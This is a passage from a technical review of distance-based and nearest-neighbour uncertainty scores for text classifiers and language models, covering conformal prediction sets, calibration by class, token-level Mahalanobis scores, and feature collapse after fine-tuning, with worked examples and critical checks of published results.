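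Correct efficiency also makes the difference look more important than it is. A set can't contain the right label alone unless that label has the highest p-value, so correct efficiency can't exceed accuracy. With two labels, either method can get close to this limit. In the film-review example, the ratios for "positive" and "negative" are reciprocals, so a cutoff at a ratio of 1 gives every review exactly one label, and correct efficiency equals accuracy. A cutoff at a probability of 0.5 does the same for softmax sets. The published figures are for the best ε found in a search. On MRPC, softmax sets fall eight pairs short of the model's accuracy, perhaps only because the search was too coarse or because few calibration pairs were close calls.

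An engineer who wants 95 per cent coverage needs to know how many sets have one label at that level, which the best correct efficiency doesn't show. The set sizes on RTE, a two-label task, are discouraging. Sets that contained the right label averaged 1.84 labels with RoBERTa-base and 1.99 with BERT-tiny, so nearly all of those from BERT-tiny contained both labels.

### The search for settings and the headline gain

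For each model and task, Vellore and Jha searched over the layer, k, the distance measure (cosine or Mahalanobis), the softmax temperature, and whether to compress the vectors with PCA. They report the setting with the highest accuracy and the one with the highest correct efficiency. They don't describe using separate data for this search, and Huang and colleagues say they looked for the highest test accuracy.

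Vellore and Jha also chose each fine-tuned model by its validation accuracy, and their scores are consistent with the sizes of the validation sets, so they probably used the same examples to choose the model, choose the settings and measure the result. The best of many settings will look better than the original model partly by luck, especially on a small test set. The accuracy gains fit this pattern. Even with the settings chosen for accuracy, RoBERTa-base gained only 0.06 points on QQP, which has 40,430 validation pairs, but 1.45 points on RTE, which has 277. A fair test would choose the layer and k on a third set of held-out examples.

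The paper's headline is an accuracy gain of up to 4.09 points for BERT-tiny over the best earlier method. No entry in its tables gives this number:

| Task, BERT-tiny | Best earlier accuracy | CONFIDE | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI (what a pronoun refers to) | 56.34 | 83.60 | 27.26 |
| CB | 53.57 | 73.21 | 19.64 |
| CoLA | 58.58 | 69.03 | 10.45 |
| QQP | 82.14 | 85.66 | 3.52 |
| MRPC | 70.10 | 73.04 | 2.94 |

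The WNLI score must be a mistake. The validation set has 71 examples, and no whole number of correct answers out of 71 gives 83.60 per cent. But 729 out of 872 does, and SST-2 has 872 validation sentences, so somebody probably copied the figures from SST-2. The CoLA gain is doubtful because about 70 per cent of CoLA's sentences are grammatically acceptable, so a classifier that called every sentence acceptable would score about as well as CONFIDE. The headline gain for BERT-small, 2.69 points, doesn't match any gain in the tables.

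### Which layer works best

Vellore and Jha conclude that early and middle layers often give better prediction sets than the last ones. Their list of best settings supports this mainly for small datasets. With BERT-small, the most accurate setting used a layer inside the model's four blocks on MRPC, RTE, WNLI and CB, the four tasks with the fewest training examples (under 4,000 each). On the other seven tasks, the most accurate setting used the layers after the last block or the softmax output.

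With RoBERTa-base, six of the ten most accurate settings used the classifier's output or the softmax probabilities. Three more used the eleventh of the twelve blocks, which is near the end of the network rather than the middle. Huang and colleagues had also found that the layer just before the classifier usually worked best.

One explanation is that a model fine-tuned on a few hundred examples memorises them, so its last layers separate the training texts well but represent new texts poorly. Earlier layers change less during fine-tuning and may keep more useful similarities between texts. But small datasets also have small validation sets, on which an unusual layer is more likely to score best by chance. An engineer with little data should include a few middle layers in the search, and otherwise start near the last layer.

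Joining all the token vectors instead of using the marker token's vector helped slightly. For BERT-small on SST-2, it raised correct efficiency from 89.1 to 89.3 per cent, a difference of two sentences. But at RoBERTa-base's maximum of 512 tokens, each text would need 393,216 numbers, so 25,000 film reviews would take up about 39 gigabytes instead of 77 megabytes. Some runs with RoBERTa-large on long texts exceeded the available memory.

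### When the method fails

CONFIDE lowered RoBERTa-base's accuracy on MultiRC from 74.7 to 43.0 per cent, which is worse than guessing between the two labels, but Vellore and Jha write that it maintains accuracy on RoBERTa models. The reported setting used the third of the twelve blocks and k = 60. Using the softmax output to find neighbours left RoBERTa-base's accuracy almost unchanged on BoolQ and would probably have done the same on MultiRC, so the search for the best setting on MultiRC may have been incomplete. An engineer can avoid this loss of accuracy by keeping the model's own label and using the prediction set only as a warning.

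On BoolQ, where the model answers a yes/no question about a passage, BERT-tiny is strongly biased towards "true". It labels 906 of the 1,237 "false" cases "true", so it gets only 26.8 per cent of them right. Coverage over all questions looks close to the target, but coverage of the "false" cases is far too low. Average credibility, the highest p-value, is 0.645 for "true" cases and 0.576 for "false" ones, so the p-values are little help in spotting the problem.

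One BoolQ question shows the cause. Its average distances to neighbours with the same label and with the other label are both between 0.16 and 0.17, so the two ratios are close to 1. CONFIDE outputs both labels with a credibility of 0.379. That is the right output for this question, and a person could then decide the answer. But when the representation mixes the two classes, many "false" questions are slightly closer to "true" examples than to "false" ones, and CONFIDE relies only on these distances.

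On CoLA, once ε exceeds 0.25, BERT-tiny's prediction sets never include the correct label for unacceptable sentences, although at ε just above 0.25 they should include it almost 75 per cent of the time. For acceptable sentences, the sets include the correct label more often than required.

This imbalance doesn't come from using distances. Giovannotti and Gammerman (2021), in *Transformer-based Conformal Predictors for Paraphrase Detection*, found it on MRPC with sets based on BERT's logits and softmax scores. At ε = 0.50, the sets missed the true label for 94 per cent of the non-paraphrases and 27 per cent of the paraphrases. About a third of the pairs are non-paraphrases, so the average error was roughly

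1/3 × 0.94 + 2/3 × 0.27 = 0.49

The guarantee concerns only this average, so it held.

### Calibrating each class separately

The usual remedy is to compute each label's p-value only from calibration examples whose true label is that label. Suppose 80 of the 99 calibration reviews are positive and 19 are negative. A new review has a ratio of 1.2 for "negative", and four calibration reviews, all negative, have ratios at least as large. If the p-value is computed from all 99 reviews, it is 5/100 = 0.05, which is not above a threshold of 0.05, so "negative" is excluded from the prediction set. If it is computed from only the 19 negative reviews, it is 5/20 = 0.25, and the label is included. With this remedy, coverage is at least 1 − ε for each true class, if new texts in that class resemble its calibration examples.

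This worked well for Giovannotti and Gammerman, whose error rates for both labels then rose in step with ε, although their prediction sets became slightly larger. It also worked for CONFINE on CIFAR-10, where the number of classes that reached their target rose from four to all ten, but accuracy fell slightly. For CONFIDE on BoolQ, it considerably improved coverage of the "false" class, but coverage remained too low at small values of ε.

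Calibration by class can't separate texts that the representation mixes together. If the distances to "true" and "false" neighbours are nearly equal, the method can cover both classes only by outputting both labels more often. Those sets reflect the uncertainty but leave the decision to a person.

Coverage can also be poor for rare classes. With RoBERTa-large on CB, which has only about 250 training examples, coverage of "neutral" stayed below 50 per cent at every ε, even with calibration by class. The p-value formula should prevent this. With 19 neutral calibration examples, for instance, no p-value can be below 1/20, so any ε under 0.05 would keep "neutral" in every set. CONFINE's version of the formula omits the ones added to the numerator and denominator, so p-values can be zero. If CONFIDE's code does the same, that could explain the result.

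Vellore and Jha attribute the low coverage to new texts that differ from the calibration texts. The choice of calibration data can create such a difference. Giovannotti and Gammerman set aside a tenth of the training pairs for calibration before fine-tuning, but CONFINE took the calibration examples for its language tasks from the training set of a RoBERTa model that was already fine-tuned. A model usually fits texts it has trained on better than new ones, so the calibration ratios come out too low. New texts then look unusual by comparison, and the prediction sets leave out true labels too often. CONFINE's coverage was still close to the target on its two language tasks, which have 67,000 and 393,000 training examples. If CONFIDE used the same procedure, the effect would probably be larger on CoLA and BoolQ, which have about 9,000 each.

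Differences between sources cause the same problem. CONFINE's coverage was far below target on microscope images of tissue when the test images came from a different clinical centre, and it recovered after Huang and colleagues shuffled the images from all centres together. An engineer should therefore recalibrate on labelled texts from the new source, as with SDM's thresholds, and include enough texts in every class.

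## Generated answers: which examples should distance be measured from?

Like most of the scores so far, CONFIDE needs labelled training examples that resemble the texts the model will receive. An engineer who has fine-tuned a classifier has those examples. But a general-purpose language model that generates its answers was trained on an enormous collection of text, which its developer usually doesn't publish. Even an engineer with access to that text would learn little from finding that an input is close to some of it, because the model may do well on some parts of the collection and badly on others.

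A written answer also has many representations instead of one, because the model computes a vector for every token at every layer. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so a 50-token answer has 1,600 vectors. There is also no fixed list of labels that neighbours could share. For example, "1889" answers the question of when the Eiffel Tower opened, but it is not a class with thousands of training examples.

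Researchers usually replace the training examples with a smaller reference set made from the model's own answers. They give the model questions with known answers and label each response "right" or "wrong".

### Distance from the tokens of good answers

Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, built such a set for eleven tasks, from school mathematics to news summaries. Their score works as follows:

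1. Let the model answer the training questions and keep the good answers. On five tasks, a good answer had to match the reference exactly. On the others, it needed more than 0.3 on AlignScore, an automatic measure of how well an answer's facts agree with the reference.
2. At each layer, collect the vectors of all tokens in the good answers, and compute their centre and spread.
3. For a new answer, compute each token's squared Mahalanobis distance to the centre and average over the tokens. This gives one number per layer.
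4. Compress the layer scores to ten numbers with PCA, and add the answer's *sequence probability*, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities.
5. Put these eleven numbers into a linear regression that predicts how bad the answer is.

The regression learns from graded answers that played no part in fitting the centres, because distances for the fitted answers would be too small.

This score measures distance to a fitted centre rather than to the nearest neighbours. Each layer has one centre for all the good tokens in a task, whatever the questions were about. The regression can also give a layer a negative weight, in which case a larger distance at that layer makes an answer look better.

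Vazhentsev and colleagues got their best results by taking each token's distance from the centre of the good answers and subtracting its distance from a second centre, fitted to answers to a set of background prompts. A token that is 12 from the first centre and 10 from the second scores 2. Rare words, which may be far from both centres, then count for less.

### The prediction rejection ratio

Summaries and long answers are often partly right, so Vazhentsev and colleagues needed a measure that allows for degrees of quality. They used the *prediction rejection ratio* (PRR). It rejects answers one at a time, most uncertain first, and computes the average quality of the remaining answers at each stage. The average over all stages is the area under the rejection curve, and

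PRR = (area for the score − area for random order) / (area for perfect order − area for random order)

Suppose a model gives two right answers, with a quality of 1, and two wrong ones, with a quality of 0. A score ranks them, from most to least uncertain, as wrong, right, wrong, right. The average quality is 0.50 before any rejection, then 0.67, 0.50 and 1.00 as answers are rejected one at a time in that order. The area is the mean of these four values, 0.667. Rejecting both wrong answers first would give the best possible area, 0.792, and rejecting in random order would give 0.5 on average.

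PRR = (0.667 − 0.500) / (0.792 − 0.500) = 0.57

The PRR is 1 for a perfect score, about 0 for a useless one, and negative for one that tends to reject the good answers first.

### Whole answers and single tokens

Distances based on one vector per answer had a PRR near or below zero on most of the eleven datasets. They helped somewhat on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but sequence probability was better even there. In the summarisation test, a similar distance distinguished BBC news from film reviews very well, so this kind of distance can detect unfamiliar inputs even though it is poor at detecting errors.

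Measuring each token's distance separately worked better than averaging the vectors first on every dataset except one, where all the distance scores did about equally well. Averaging first can hide tokens that lie far from the centre. If one token lies 3 standard deviations to the left of the centre and another 3 to the right, their average lies at the centre and has a distance of 0, but the average of their squared distances is 9. Using separate tokens also provides more data for estimating a large spread matrix, which is hard to estimate from few vectors. With one vector per answer, 2,000 answers supply 2,000 vectors of 4,096 numbers, but with one vector per token and 50 tokens per answer, they supply 100,000.

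Token distances usually worked best at the middle layers. Limiting the reference set to answers graded as good raised the PRR by 0.2 to 0.3 on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and on the medical questions in MedQUAD.

The table gives the PRR for Llama 3.1 8B. The sampling column shows SAR, which had the best average rank among the methods that compare several sampled answers. The small network is SAPLMA, an earlier method that predicts correctness from a middle layer's vectors without measuring distances.

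| Task | Sequence probability | Sampling | Small network | Trained token distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Multiple-choice exams (MMLU) | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
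| One-sentence news summaries (XSum) | −0.34 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.37 |

The trained distance had the best average rank over all the tasks, but its large gain on MMLU with Llama, from 0.41 to 0.82, did not carry over to Gemma 2 9B, where sequence probability alone scored 0.78 and the trained distance 0.77. The gain with Llama therefore reflects Llama's weak sequence probabilities as much as the value of distance. On GSM8K, the trained distance beat sequence probability with both models. But with Gemma it scored 0.669 and the small network scored 0.667, which suggests that most of the gain came from having graded answers to train on.

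Computing the score or a hybrid version of it added 5 to 8 per cent to the time needed to generate an answer, whereas the methods that sample five answers added 315 to 700 per cent. The small network added 0.04 per cent. For a new task, grading answers is a larger burden than computing the score, although on most datasets 200 to 500 graded answers were nearly as good as several thousand.

### Leaving the training tasks

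A team that deploys a general-purpose model can't grade answers for every task its users will think of. Vazhentsev and colleagues therefore trained the score on 400 answers from each dataset except one, then tested it on the one left out. They also tested a hybrid that follows the HUQ rule but uses sequence probability instead of softmax confidence and the trained distance instead of the raw distance.

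| Task left out | Sequence probability | Distance, trained on this task | Distance, trained on other tasks | Hybrid, trained on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Medical questions (MedQUAD) | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Dialogue summaries (SamSum) | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| SciQ | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| MMLU | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

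On the first three tasks, the distance score trained elsewhere did worse than sequence probability, which needs no training. The hybrid did much better, but on TruthfulQA and MedQUAD it only matched sequence probability, presumably because the rule relied almost entirely on that probability. Distance clearly improved the hybrid on MMLU and improved it somewhat on SciQ.

On MMLU, the hybrid scored 0.77 when it was trained on other tasks but only 0.61 when it was trained on MMLU itself. More relevant training data should not lower the score, so the hybrid's thresholds probably vary a good deal with the sample used to choose them.

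### Distance to right and to wrong answers

A method that fits one centre to the good answers uses the wrong answers only in the regression. In *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) fitted one centre to right answers and another to wrong ones, then measured every token's Mahalanobis distance to both. A token at distance 2 from the right-answer centre and 6 from the wrong-answer centre looks safe. Unlike the trust score, the method keeps the two distances separate, so it can tell an ambiguous token, which is near both centres, from an unusual one, which is far from both.

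Xu and colleagues measured these distances between sets of statistics about each token's vector, rather than between the representations themselves. Each layer of a language model contains a sub-network, the MLP, that researchers regard as the main store of facts, and its output is added to the token's vector. The statistics are the size of this contribution, how far the vector turned, and the angles between the vector and the average directions for right and wrong answers, which makes 252 numbers per token for Llama 3 8B. A set of decision trees then combines the two distances with the token's probability.

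AUROC for separating right from wrong answers ranged from 68 to 88 per cent across six question sets and three small models. With Gemma 3 4B on TruthfulQA, it was 86 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for the best alternative, which asks the model whether its own answer is true. But TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, and a test set held about 80 of them. On a set of common-sense questions, the lead was one point, 72 per cent against 71.

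The comparison with the earlier distance score is less fair. Xu and colleagues included only the untrained version of Vazhentsev and colleagues' token distance, which had an AUROC between 41 and 71 per cent. They later gave the other baselines the same kind of training as their own method, but left this one out. The results therefore don't show that distances between the 252 numbers work better than distances between ordinary representations.

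To decide when the model should abstain, Xu and colleagues let the engineer choose the share of questions to answer. Suppose the model gets 600 of 1,000 calibration questions right, and the engineer wants it to answer half. If 420 of the 500 answers with the lowest uncertainty are right, that is 70 per cent of all the right ones, and the lower bound on accuracy among answered questions is

0.70 / (0.50 + 1/1,001) × 0.60 = 0.84

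This is almost the same as the 84 per cent accuracy already measured on those 500 answers. The engineer therefore sets how often the model answers, and the accuracy depends on how well the score ranks the answers. The bound is also weaker than the paper's word "guarantee" suggests, because the proof treats the 60 per cent measured on the calibration questions as the exact chance that the next answer is right, when it is only an estimate.

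### Looking up actual neighbours

Scores based on individual neighbours seem to be rarer for generated text. Translation is the easiest case, because a translation model learns from a limited set of sentence pairs. *Beyond Glass-Box Features* (2021) finds the training sentences closest to the input, and those closest to the output, by counting the edits needed to turn one sentence into another. It treats smaller distances as a sign of a better translation. Khandelwal, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Nearest Neighbor Machine Translation*, searched far larger collections of up to billions of stored examples, but used the neighbours to choose the next token rather than to judge the result.

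For question answering, Yin, Srinivasa and Chang (2024), in *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension*, took neighbours from the model's answers to other questions. They needed no grades. For each answer they found the 500 nearest others at one layer and estimated the *local intrinsic dimension*, roughly the number of directions in which the points around the answer spread out:

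dimension = 1 / average of ln(distance to the farthest neighbour / distance to each nearer one)

With three neighbours at distances of 1, 2 and 4, the dimension is 1 / 1.04 = 0.96. With neighbours at 3.6, 3.8 and 4, it is about 12.8. A high value therefore means that the neighbours are all about equally far away. Yin and colleagues expected wrong answers to have higher values, because wrong answers mix a question written by a person with text that departs from ordinary language.

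Across four question sets, a refined version of the estimate had an average AUROC of 74.6 per cent with Llama 2 7B. *Semantic entropy*, which samples ten answers, groups those with the same meaning and measures the spread over the groups, averaged 69.4 per cent. The gap was smaller with the 13B model, at 76.4 per cent for the refined estimate and 73.6 per cent for semantic entropy.

The estimate isn't very local, since 500 neighbours are a quarter of the 2,000 answers in each set. Like the trust score, it ignores absolute distance. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) found that, in the language models it examined, the distances to the 1st and 64th neighbours grew by similar amounts over the early layers. This pushes their ratios towards 1 and raises the estimated dimension, so values from different layers are not comparable.

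Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, came closest to the classifier methods. They looked up the 20 most similar questions in a graded reference set and recorded how similar each one was and whether the model had answered it correctly. If 14 of the 20 answers were right, the model's success rate on similar questions is 0.70, which takes the place of label agreement. A simple classifier combines this information with the confidence the model states when asked. A separate program computes the question vectors, so the method works with closed models such as GPT-4.1.

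The neighbours helped only a little. These are AUROCs for GPT-4.1, in per cent:

| Task | Stated confidence | With neighbours | Best score from 20 extra samples | Everything combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense questions | 74.3 | 74.7 | 64.5 | 77.0 |
| Google search queries | 71.5 | 73.5 | 70.9 | 77.4 |
| SciQ | 89.5 | 89.4 | 65.3 | 91.1 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 63.2 | 66.7 | 76.9 | 78.2 |

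Over these four tasks and two smaller versions of the model, adding neighbours raised AUROC by about 1.5 points on average, no more than the typical variation between runs. The results in the last column are considerably better, but they don't separate the effect of neighbours from the effect of combining the sampling scores. Temperature scaling of the stated confidence gave a lower calibration error (ECE) than the classifier with neighbours in 7 of the 12 cases.

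If distance is measured between questions, and a model answers the same question "1889" on one occasion and "1887" on another, both answers have the same neighbours and the same success rate. The neighbours can indicate that the question is of a difficult kind, but only the stated confidence can distinguish between the two answers.

### Distances that need no reference set

Some methods with "nearest neighbour" in their description compare an answer with nothing the model has seen before. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, sampled ten answers to the same question and measured how similar they were to each other:

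uncertainty = −average over answers i of ln( Σ exp(similarity of i and j / τ) )

The sum runs over all the sampled answers j, including i itself. With two answers and τ = 1, the score is −ln(e + e) = −1.69 if the answers are identical, since every similarity is then 1, and rises to −ln(e + 1) = −1.31 if they have nothing in common. Semantic entropy treats any two answers with different meanings as equally different, so ten long answers that each differ slightly from the others get the maximum score, whereas Nguyen and colleagues' formula still distinguishes near-agreement from real disagreement.

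This belongs with repeated sampling and ensembles, and it shares their cost and their blindness to a mistake that every answer repeats.

*FATHOMS-RAG* (2025) uses the phrase "nearest-neighbor hallucination detection" for a different method. It searches examples labelled "statement" or "abstention" to distinguish confident replies from ones like "I cannot answer the question". Whether a reply is correct has to be determined separately.

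### What representations add to confidence

Several detectors from 2026 train a *linear probe* on the model's representations, called *hidden states* in this literature, instead of measuring distance. The probe multiplies each number in the vector by a learned weight and adds up the results. *Grounding Probes* (2026) has a second model read the answer and averages that model's vectors for the answer's tokens. Its probe takes under half a millisecond. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) describes a probe that can run before the model writes anything.

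A distance score draws on the same vectors, so it matters how much information they add to the model's output. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, tested this with linear probes. They first built a strong predictor from the prompt, the answer's text and format, the token probabilities, and the agreement between repeated answers, then added the hidden states.

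One of their tasks asked for the catalogue number of a software weakness or hacking technique, and an answer counted as an error if it contained a number that didn't exist. The other was a multiple-choice test on cybersecurity. AUROCs are in per cent:

| Task and model | Output only | Hidden states only | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue numbers, Qwen 2.5 7B | 98.9 | 94.4 | 99.1 | 0.2 |
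| Catalogue numbers, Llama 3.1 8B | 97.1 | 91.5 | 97.5 | 0.4 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.0 | 82.9 | 84.9 | 2.9 |
| Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7 | 79.2 | 80.6 | 6.0 |

Hidden states alone did best on the catalogue numbers, but they also added the least there. That task left little to gain, since the number alone gave an AUROC of 98 per cent for Qwen. In the multiple-choice test, Llama usually explained its choice, and including the explanation in the output predictor reduced the gain from hidden states from 6.0 to 3.9 points. Removing the token probabilities and repeated answers increased the gain but made the combined predictor worse.

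*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found a larger gain on logic problems, where adding hidden states to an answer's length and token probabilities raised AUROC by 9.5 points on 510 new questions and by the same amount on another 599. The paper's output features didn't include repeated answers, so the gain might be smaller over a predictor as strong as Li and colleagues'.

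These results don't limit how well distance scores can do. A squared distance depends on products of the vector's numbers, which a linear probe can't compute, so a distance might capture something that these probes miss. An engineer with a few hundred graded answers can run the same test for a given task by fitting a predictor to the output alone, adding the distance, and keeping it only if the ranking of new answers improves.

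## Near but wrong, far but right: where distance does not track error

Adding a distance to a model's confidence can improve the ranking of its answers only if wrong predictions tend to lie farther from the reference set than right ones. With film reviews, all four combinations occur:

| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Near the training examples | "A tense, clever thriller" | An ironic rave that the model takes at face value |
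| Far from them | A restaurant review full of "delicious" and "perfect" | A review in a language the model has barely seen |

Distance works as intended on the thriller and the foreign review. It misses the wrong prediction on the ironic rave, so nobody checks it, and it flags the correct prediction on the restaurant review, so an editor wastes time checking it.

### How common an input is and how likely an error is

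Distance is a rough estimate of how common inputs like x are in the training data, written p(x). The chance of an error is 1 − p(ŷ | x), where ŷ is the predicted label and p(ŷ | x) is the share of inputs like x for which that label is correct. The two are related, but only loosely. Models usually learn labels better where they have many examples, but if even an ideal classifier would get 40 per cent of ironic reviews wrong, collecting ten times as many of them makes the distances smaller without bringing the error rate below 40 per cent.

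Take 100 reviews from two sources. Every film review is at distance 1 from its nearest training examples and every restaurant review is at distance 5:

| Source | Distance | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 film reviews | 1 | 45 | 5 |
| 50 restaurant reviews | 5 | 45 | 5 |

Distance separates the sources perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but it detects errors no better than chance. Pairing each of the 10 wrong predictions with each of the 90 right ones gives 900 pairs. The wrong prediction is farther away in 5 × 45 = 225 pairs and nearer in another 225, and the remaining 450 are ties. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC for errors is (225 + 450/2) / 900 = 0.50.

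If the model gets 10 restaurant reviews wrong instead of 5, the AUROC for errors rises only to 0.60, even though the error rate on restaurant reviews is then twice that on film reviews. If it gets only 2 wrong, the AUROC falls to 0.38. The AUROC for telling the sources apart is 1 in all three cases, so an engineer can't use it to tell which case applies.

### Feature collapse

A network can discard whatever makes an unfamiliar input different, and so give it the same representation as familiar ones. This is called *feature collapse*. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a network trained on two classes that formed two clouds of points on a plane. When given points from all over the plane, the network mapped them onto a single line. A point from an area with no training data landed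 on top of one class's training examples, so no distance between their representations could have flagged it as unfamiliar.

Training for class separation encourages collapse because the loss doesn't reward keeping any other information. Suppose a network represents each review by two numbers, one for sentiment and one for subject. A film rave is at (3, 0) and a restaurant rave is at (3, 8), so they are 8 apart. The output layer uses only the sentiment number. If training shrinks the subject number to zero, the loss stays the same but the two raves coincide. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) add in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* that discarding information can even help on the training data when a shortcut predicts the labels well.

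The rave restaurant review still gets the right label. The danger is a text whose label depends on information the network discarded. The model then mislabels the text, and the text's neighbours are close and have the label the model wrongly predicted. Something similar can happen with familiar inputs, as when BERT-tiny put many "false" BoolQ questions closer to "true" ones. An attacker can also cause it deliberately, as Sitawarin and Wagner did with altered digits.

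### Keeping representations sensitive to the input

The usual remedy is to limit how much the network can shrink or stretch distances:

a × input distance ≤ representation distance ≤ b × input distance

The lower limit on the distance between two inputs' representations keeps different inputs apart (*sensitivity*), and the upper limit stops small changes in the input from having huge effects (*smoothness*). Many networks have *residual connections*, in which each block adds a correction f(x) to its input x. Spectral normalisation can limit how much f stretches distances. If the corrections for two inputs differ by at most half the distance between the inputs, two inputs that are 4 apart come out of the block between 2 and 6 apart. The guarantee weakens quickly with depth, since after ten such blocks the lower limit is about 4 × 0.5¹⁰ = 0.004, so the experiments are more informative than the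 theory.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested the constraint on models whose output layer computes confidence from distance. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data, the constraint raised one model's AUROC from 49.8 to 95.9 per cent and another's from 87.6 to 95.8 per cent. The constrained models also used a different network design, which may explain some of the improvement.

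Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) showed in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* that a special output layer is unnecessary. Their method, DDU, fits a centre and spread to each class and scores an input by the density these imply. With an ordinary softmax classifier, spectral normalisation and residual connections, DDU had an AUROC of 97.9 per cent on house numbers, compared with 94.4 for softmax and 97.7 for an ensemble of five. On a much harder set of unfamiliar photographs, it reached only 59.4 per cent with one residual network and 51.7 with a network without residual connections.

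DDU's density doesn't distinguish clear digits from ambiguous ones, since both are familiar. Mukhoti and colleagues therefore recommend checking the density first and, if it is high, using the softmax probabilities to judge whether the input is ambiguous. They tested each score by using it to choose which digits to label from a pool of 1,000 clear and 60,000 ambiguous ones. Choosing by density gave 70 per cent accuracy after 240 labels, while softmax uncertainty never got above about 50 per cent because it kept selecting ambiguous digits.

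Postels and colleagues then asked whether such methods also find errors. They trained networks on clean images and tested them on images with increasing noise, blur and other damage. They also tested networks that label every pixel of a simulated street scene as the light fades and the rain gets heavier. Postels and colleagues call the property they measured calibration, but these figures are AUROCs for separating right predictions from wrong ones, in per cent:

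| Method | Damaged CIFAR-10 | Damaged CIFAR-100 | Simulated streets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 78.2 | 76.2 | 85.4 |
| MC dropout | 86.6 | 81.8 | 84.3 |
| Deep ensemble | 85.0 | 82.4 | 86.3 |
| SNGP | 83.3 | 78.8 | 85.3 |
| DDU's density | 67.3 | 63.5 | 46.7 |

DDU's density did worse than plain softmax every time, and on the street scenes it was worse than chance. SNGP uses the same kind of constraint but builds distance into the output layer, so the predicted probabilities depend on it. Postels and colleagues write that SNGP consistently beat softmax, although the two performed equally on the street scenes. They also varied the constraint's strength on rotated digits and found no clear link between a stronger constraint and a better ranking of errors.

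This test used only the density and is strong evidence against relying on density alone, but Mukhoti and colleagues never proposed density as a complete error score.

### What fine-tuning removes from a language model

Fine-tuning a language model can cause partial collapse. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, and Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, measured how well the distance to the k-th neighbour detects unfamiliar text before and after fine-tuning RoBERTa. The figures are AUROCs in per cent, and Chen and colleagues' are averages over four pairs of datasets:

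| Unfamiliar text | Study | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same task, another source | Chen and colleagues | 92.7 | 72.6 |
| Short film-review sentences instead of IMDb reviews | Uppaal and colleagues | 96.7 | 86.5 |
| Classes missing from the training data | Chen and colleagues | 78.7 | 89.5 |
| News on topics missing from the training data | Uppaal and colleagues | 81.6 | 92.5 |

Fine-tuning makes texts from a new source harder to detect, but texts from a new class easier. Uppaal and colleagues found that the angle between the centres of positive and negative IMDb reviews grew from 0.6 to 87 degrees during fine-tuning. The reviews had split from one cluster into two, and unfamiliar texts tended to fall between the classes they most resembled.

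Chen and colleagues also checked what the model forgets while being fine-tuned on short film-review sentences. They repeatedly tested how well its representations could be used to detect a sentence's length and whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. Results on both tests got worse as training went on, as did the model's ability to recognise IMDb reviews as unfamiliar. Length is an obvious clue for recognising those reviews, since they average 230 tokens and the training sentences average 19.

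With Mahalanobis distance, FPR@95 for new sources was 81 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. Training the output layer before the rest of the model lowered it to 60 per cent, still double the 30 per cent measured without fine-tuning. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?* (2023), freezing the original model and training only a few added parameters did not damage the representations of image-text models. Chen and colleagues' method, GNOME, combines distances from the original and the fine-tuned model, and its FPR@95 was on average 8 points lower than the best earlier method's.

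The original model can't replace the fine-tuned one for finding errors, because its two class centres are only 0.6 degrees apart, so a review's position is almost no help in telling whether the review is positive. The collapse from fine-tuning is also far from total, since Baran and colleagues' fine-tuned RoBERTa still distinguished Yelp reviews from film reviews very well.

### Reviews that differ by one word

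Changing one word can reverse a review's meaning. *CLINE* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "creepy but ultimately unsatisfying thriller", which BERT correctly classifies as negative. BERT still classifies it as negative when "satisfying" replaces "unsatisfying". The new sentence shares almost every word with a negative one, and if its representation is among those of negative reviews, its closeness to them and their agreement on the label will both support the wrong prediction.

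How often this happens can be estimated from *contrast sets*, in which people make small edits to test reviews that reverse the correct label. Wang and colleagues report these accuracies on IMDb, in per cent:

| Model | Original reviews | Edited reviews | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 92.2 | 89.8 | 82.4 |
| RoBERTa | 93.6 | 93.0 | 87.1 |

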